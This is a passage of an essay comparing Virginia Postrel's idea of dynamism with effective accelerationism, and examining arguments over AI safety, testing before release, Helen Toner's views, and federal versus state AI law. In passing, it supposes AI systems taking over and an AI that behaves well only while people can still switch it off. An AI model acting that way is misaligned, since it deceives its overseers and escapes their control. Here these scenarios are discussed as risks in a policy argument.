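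Verdon was more reassuring with Fridman. He thought humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, while other AI systems would develop without any tie to biology. Fridman raised the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that customers decide which AIs keep running, much as people turned wolves into dogs. The comparison holds only while humans do the choosing, which his theory of energy doesn't guarantee.

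Postrel's account of improvement is compatible with people altering themselves. But it relies on people's complaints to show what counts as an improvement. If no people were left, there would be no complaints to go by unless the machines had their own.

### Can physics supply the values?

A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who thinks it wrong to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Even if the doctor were right about the universe's will, the woman would still have no reason to refuse treatment.

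Verdon answered a similar challenge from Fridman by comparing thermodynamics to gravity. He said people have to obey gravity whether or not they believe in it, and thermodynamics is there "whether we like it or not". The comparison doesn't help him much, because a physical law doesn't give people a reason to act, and it holds without a movement to promote it. If people can choose to slow technology down, as e/acc supporters fear, then no physical law forces them to accelerate it.

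He might mean only that societies which refuse to grow will fall behind those that don't. That would give a society that wants to survive a reason to keep up, but it wouldn't show that the outcome of the competition is good.

Verdon also defends energy as a measure of progress. He told Fridman that effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, which are subjective, and that GDP depends on a currency whose value changes. Energy is physical, and he thinks it is hard to game. But heating empty buildings could raise a country's score, and insulating houses might lower it. The founders write about converting energy into "utility", but they seem to mean whatever helps civilisation maintain itself and grow, which makes the argument circular.

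His better reasons have little to do with physics. He told Fridman that people cooperate more when the amount they have to share is growing, and that a larger civilisation could support more future humans. Postrel could weigh these reasons without accepting his claims about entropy.

Verdon's cosmic language may be only partly serious. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his line about building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", but he told Fridman that such talk was playful, on the boundary between joking and not. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (May 2025) accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to "a technological imperative framed as inevitable". This criticism is fair against the argument from thermodynamics but weaker against Verdon's case for cooperation and future people.

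Verdon hasn't dropped the physics. In April 2026, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* presented a debate between him and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, calls for a more careful acceleration that avoids concentrated power and loss of control. The chapter list in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* has about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation before the two reach their "core disagreement". That July, Hsu's interview with Verdon, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, spent almost 23 minutes on the "EAC Physics Framework". The chapter titles don't show whether he has revised the details. The debate also covered open source and decentralisation, which the movement's founders were already promoting when they spoke to Andreessen in 2023.

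### Borrowing or common descent?

The founders credit England, Fisher, Land and Srinivasan in the *Notes*, but not Postrel. No known e/acc writer cites her either, though this is weak evidence because the movement's members worked out much of their thinking in tweets and audio chats. Verdon used the word "dynamism" twice with Fridman, once beside "variance" and "adaptability", and both times in its everyday sense. "Technocratic" is a common term in politics, and a physicist could easily contrast "static" with "dynamic" without having read Postrel.

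The similarities more likely come from shared sources, and evolutionary thought is the one with the best evidence. Postrel drew on simulated evolution for her rules, and Verdon describes both markets and research as a search through many possible designs. The evidence that Hayek is a shared source is weaker, because the founders don't cite him. They may have absorbed his argument second-hand, as many defenders of markets do.

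There is also a slight connection to Popper. In the diyhpl.us transcript, another speaker defends David Deutsch, a physicist and prominent admirer of Popper, while arguing that people can learn how a complex system behaves only by repeated discovery.

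## Whether dynamism supports the case against AI safety and regulation

The idea that people learn how a complex system behaves only by trying things is also at the root of the accelerationist case on AI. Andreessen never sets the case out step by step, but its parts are all in the manifesto:

1. Nobody can foresee AI's uses or its harms.
2. Trial and error will expose the harms, and people will correct them.
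3. Rules written in advance stop this learning.
4. Delay costs lives.
5. So nobody should slow AI down.

The claim about foresight comes from Hayek. The claim about correction is much bolder than anything in Postrel's book. Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology can't solve. He says the precautionary principle would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that a missing AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, "a form of murder". His list of names for the "demoralization campaign" against technology includes "risk management" and "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival.

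Andreessen had made a similar case in his June 2023 post "Why AI Will Save the World". SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI "will not destroy the world". According to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023), he wrote the post because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Ten days after it came out, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), the two men discussed why the free market should decide AI's future.

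Other opponents of AI regulation use Postrel's division directly. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* combines "dynamism versus stasism" with "permissionless innovation", the policy analyst Adam Thierer's term for responding to actual problems instead of heading off theoretical ones. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* cites her book in favour of light regulation, but calls the dynamists' opponents "statists" instead of "stasists". This slip makes any government rule look suspect, whereas Postrel's dynamists want some general rules and expect courts to enforce them.

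### Testing before release

The strength of the attack on the precautionary principle depends on which version of the principle a regulator adopts. AEI's *Regulating AI*, an interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell, describes a strict version, which allows a technology only if someone can guarantee that it will do no harm. Postrel's history of the contact lens is good evidence against this version, because nobody could have given such a guarantee in the 1880s. But the interview also describes looser versions, under which developers test a technology and then release it in limited ways, or show that the harm stays below a set level. Testing before release is still a form of experiment, but it exposes fewer people. Fick, for example, tried his lenses on rabbits before he wore them.

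The policy analyst Dean Ball has a more careful argument for waiting, which the podcaster Robert Wiblin summarises. Early rules might address the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power, or use the wrong tools, such as limits based on a model's computing power when regulating companies would be better. They might also create agencies that AI companies then capture. Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, in 2024. A year later he supported its successor, SB 53, because new "reasoning models" had impressed him. A dynamist would hope for this kind of learning, but waiting to learn works only if the evidence arrives before the damage.

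### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and error requires that somebody survive the error. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new AI system carried a 1 per cent chance of a loss from which humanity could never recover, and that the risks were independent. Then:

chance of surviving *n* trials = 0.99ⁿ

If the risk in each trial is one in 100, the chance of survival is about 90 per cent after ten trials and about 37 per cent after 100. Cutting the risk to one in 1,000 only delays the decline, because the chance of survival still falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 trials.

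Decentralisation doesn't help here as it does in an ordinary market. Ten companies that each try ten lens designs will learn more than one company trying ten, and a bad design hurts only its own customers. But if any of 100 AI systems could ruin everybody, the careful companies' customers would lose as much as the careless company's, and the market discipline that Andreessen relies on would come too late to prevent it.

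An accelerationist can answer that the risk won't stay constant, because people learn from each system how to make the next one safer. This is a good answer, since if the risk began at 1 per cent and halved with every trial, the chance of surviving any number of trials would be about 98 per cent. But it depends largely on whether people can learn about large failures from small ones, as they did with contact lenses. They might not be able to with an AI that behaved well only while people could still switch it off, and the risk might also rise as the systems become more capable.

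Andreessen says AI won't destroy the world, while Verdon says nobody can estimate the chance that it will. Neither answer fits easily with the rest of the case against AI safety and regulation. If AI's harms are impossible to foresee, Andreessen can't be sure that none of them will be fatal, and a chance that nobody can estimate could still be above zero.

The claim about lost lives has the same difficulty, since it assumes that we know roughly what AI will cure. Andreessen could reply that he is only weighing probable benefits, but then his opponents may weigh probable harms. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that abolished death would save about that many lives by arriving a year sooner. If AI also had a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 80 million. On these hypothetical figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed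 the risk, but a terrible mistake if it merely moved the same work to another country.

Opponents of regulation can also argue that AI needs no legal framework of its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for relying on the common law, the general principles that judges develop from one dispute to the next. It argues that special laws for new technologies protect established companies, suppress experiments and soon go out of date. This is close to Postrel's preference for general rules that change slowly, and it seems right for most uses of AI. But the common law often acts after an injury, by making the person responsible pay. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its resources, and after an irrecoverable loss there might be no courts to order payment.

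### Toner's dynamist version of AI safety

Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, used Postrel's book to criticise the AI safety community while defending its main concern. Toner was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and she read the book because Thierer recommended it. She thinks critics are wrong to call safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk. Those she knows are early adopters who like long-shot bets with huge potential rewards. She argues that critics are really bothered by some advocates' preference for control.

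Toner's main example is Bostrom's paper on dangerous inventions, which had also alarmed bayeslord. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that would destroy civilisation unless the whole world was already under constant surveillance. Toner replies that if black balls exist, we are probably doomed anyway. She thinks many dangerous inventions are more likely to be grey, meaning that the risk depends on how society handles them. She adds that people who plan only for black balls forget how much harm their plans would do in a world without any.

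She finds the same taste for control in several other ideas:

- the assumption that it is safer to have few leading AI projects, or only one
- "nonproliferation", which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands
- the push in 2023 to make developers get a licence before training the most advanced models
- the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", which usually ends with a single project building human-level AI first

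Toner had helped run two workshops on the licensing proposal in August 2023, which concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time. The single project is the clearest case of Postrel's "one best way", because it would have no rival to expose its mistakes.

But Toner doesn't conclude that AI is safe to leave alone, because AI could itself end a dynamic future if people used it to seize power, if AI systems took over, or if humans gradually gave up control of their own affairs. A society that prevented these disasters by concentrating power would also lose its dynamism.

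For this argument, Toner has to treat human agency as a core part of dynamism. She admits that Postrel doesn't write about it directly, but is confident that Postrel wouldn't celebrate a world in which rich companies created and competed while most people couldn't take part. By the same reasoning, a lively economy run by AIs wouldn't count as dynamic if the humans were dead or powerless. In a footnote, Toner says that dynamism without human (or post-human) agency leads to "e/acc-style entropy-maxxing", or to what Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children".

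This goes beyond Postrel's book but is a natural extension of it. Her first rule protects people's freedom to act on what they know, and in her account, improvement begins with someone's complaint. Accelerationists could object that the engineers who build AI have agency too. They do, but a dynamist who cares about everyone's freedom to experiment can't let one group's experiment stop everyone else from experimenting.

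Toner then compares some existing policy ideas with Postrel's five rules, and says openly that she has no full solution.

| Policy | How Toner connects it with the rules |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | People get information they can act on, critics can do their work, and commitments become easier to make |
| Independent audits | Auditors help to create and enforce credible commitments, and could form one of the nested frameworks |
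| Open models, which anyone can download | Many people can use, test and study them |
| Building defensive technologies first | She finds no clear match |

The first two policies mostly produce information, so they help only if somebody can act on it. An audit may find that a model is dangerous, but the company may still release it. Open models raise a different problem, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Toner allows for this by asking for "some precautionary friction" before companies release the most advanced ones.

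### Speed and direction

Postrel's rules also take time to work. The fishers of Alanya needed more than a decade to find a good system, and the fishery survived that long. People find it harder to make lasting commitments when circumstances change every few months, and they can't compare competing sets of rules that go out of date before anyone sees the results. E/acc's founders are fond of evolution, so they might accept a comparison with mutation. It supplies the variety that selection needs, but above a certain rate, harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them.

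A dynamist could reply that legislatures are even slower than fishers, so fast change is a reason to keep the rules few and simple. That is a fair objection to detailed regulation, but it doesn't support going faster.

A society can also develop some technologies faster than others, a possibility Andreessen leaves out when he contrasts acceleration with "deceleration". A country could build houses and power stations faster while training the most powerful AI models more slowly. Within AI, researchers could work harder on detecting cyberattacks than on carrying them out. Toner calls this differential technological development, and it is the idea behind Buterin's d/acc.

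Favoring defensive technologies raises Hayek's knowledge problem again, because somebody has to judge which technologies are defensive. A policy in which one ministry decides for everyone is technocratic. Letting many funders, companies and laboratories decide for themselves is much closer to what Postrel wanted, but it gives nobody the power to stop a single laboratory from developing offensive technologies.

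### One federal law or fifty state laws

Andreessen's firm, a16z, accepts some regulation of AI. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for a national framework that protects people from harm while safeguarding innovation and competition. The firm objects to having a different law in every state. In February 2025 its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment". In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), he said that America could not have a proper national strategy with "a state-by-state patchwork".

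a16z argues partly that new state laws burden start-ups more than large companies. A start-up may have to take engineers off its product to comply, while a large platform can absorb the cost. The firm's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says a patchwork of state laws could "cripple Little Tech", its name for start-ups. The firm wants the federal government to take responsibility for laws on how developers design and build AI models and how the models perform.

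President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI in November 2025 and followed with an executive order a month later. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jung (2026) wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would require a deal between the parties.

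The opposition came from both parties too. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* mentions that a Republican wrote a letter from nearly 300 state lawmakers, and that Florida's Republican governor refused to drop his own plans. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the House draft was the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. By September, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) was describing a political fund, partly financed by OpenAI's president, that also wanted to override the states.

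At first sight, all this contradicts Postrel's fifth rule, which favours "nested, competing frameworks". It also conflicts with Andreessen's professed love of "variance" and Verdon's praise for the states' separate Covid policies. By that logic, each state's AI law is an experiment that the federal government should leave alone.

However, the firm can fairly reply that rules compete only if people can choose between them, as McDonald's customers can. A start-up in Texas that sells software online has customers in every state, so it must obey all fifty states' laws or stop selling in some of them. The strictest large state may then set the rule for the whole country, even though no one outside that state voted on it. A single general law could be the stable outer framework that Postrel's rules need.

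Whether a federal law overriding the states would fit dynamism depends on what it contains. A law that determined which state's rules apply to which company would leave the states free to experiment. One that prescribed how everyone must build AI models, and banned the states from adding anything, would be another "one best way". If Congress overrode the states without putting much in their place, the country would lose fifty sources of evidence about regulation without gaining a new one. The three-year limit is the most dynamist part of the House draft, because Congress would have to revisit the question.

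The federal government has moved towards checking models before their release. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the 2026 executive order on advanced AI rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order also provides for a benchmark to detect when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

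Some opponents of heavy regulation were content with the order. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the order promotes AI while taking security into account. The letter's writer has long worried that overregulation would stifle AI, but isn't part of e/acc.

### Postrel on AI

Postrel's own remarks on AI are mostly about work and creativity. In *AI Slop and Human Play* (September 2025), she compares "slop", the flood of poor AI-generated content, with the spam that nearly made email useless around 2000. Filters solved that problem, and she suspects AI agents will filter out slop too. She expects AI to replace a good deal of what passes for creative work, and says nobody has an inalienable right "to get paid for routine brain work".

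She is more enthusiastic about people who use AI to do things they couldn't do before. One of her examples is a New Yorker who understood rent regulation and used an AI tool to build a simulator of the city's rent board. Users set the permitted rent increases and see how the finances of different buildings change. His knowledge made the simulator useful, and AI did most of the programming. Postrel has also written about abuses of AI. In February 2026 her newsletter covered a wave of AI-written emails that scammers were sending to authors.

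Postrel's longest recent comments came in an August 2026 interview, *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (Lindsey, 2026). She expects AI's effects on work to be slow and complicated, with some movement from white-collar jobs to work that must be done in person. She thinks there will be winners and losers, and that "it's not going to all be skewed one way or the other". Lindsey was gloomier and expected AI to help people at the top the most. Postrel answered that it can also help people who are now shut out, and mentioned a nephew who makes furniture and uses AI to run his business.

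She also thinks most people who worry about AI are simply afraid of losing their income, as the original Luddites were. She blames some of the pessimism on journalists, whose industry has been losing jobs to the internet for 25 years.

Postrel's forecast is much more gradual than the "intelligence takeoff" that Andreessen predicts. If AI changes work slowly, people will have time to notice and correct mistakes, as Postrel assumes in her book. But her forecast is about jobs, and we can't infer from it how she would weigh the risk of an irreversible loss.

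Postrel has hosted discussion of AI regulation more than she has advocated a position on it. The guest on the first episode of her podcast was Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047. In her notes to the episode, *Dean Ball on AI regulation*, she links to his article "California's Effort to Strangle AI" and calls his writing excellent, but doesn't give her own view of the bill.
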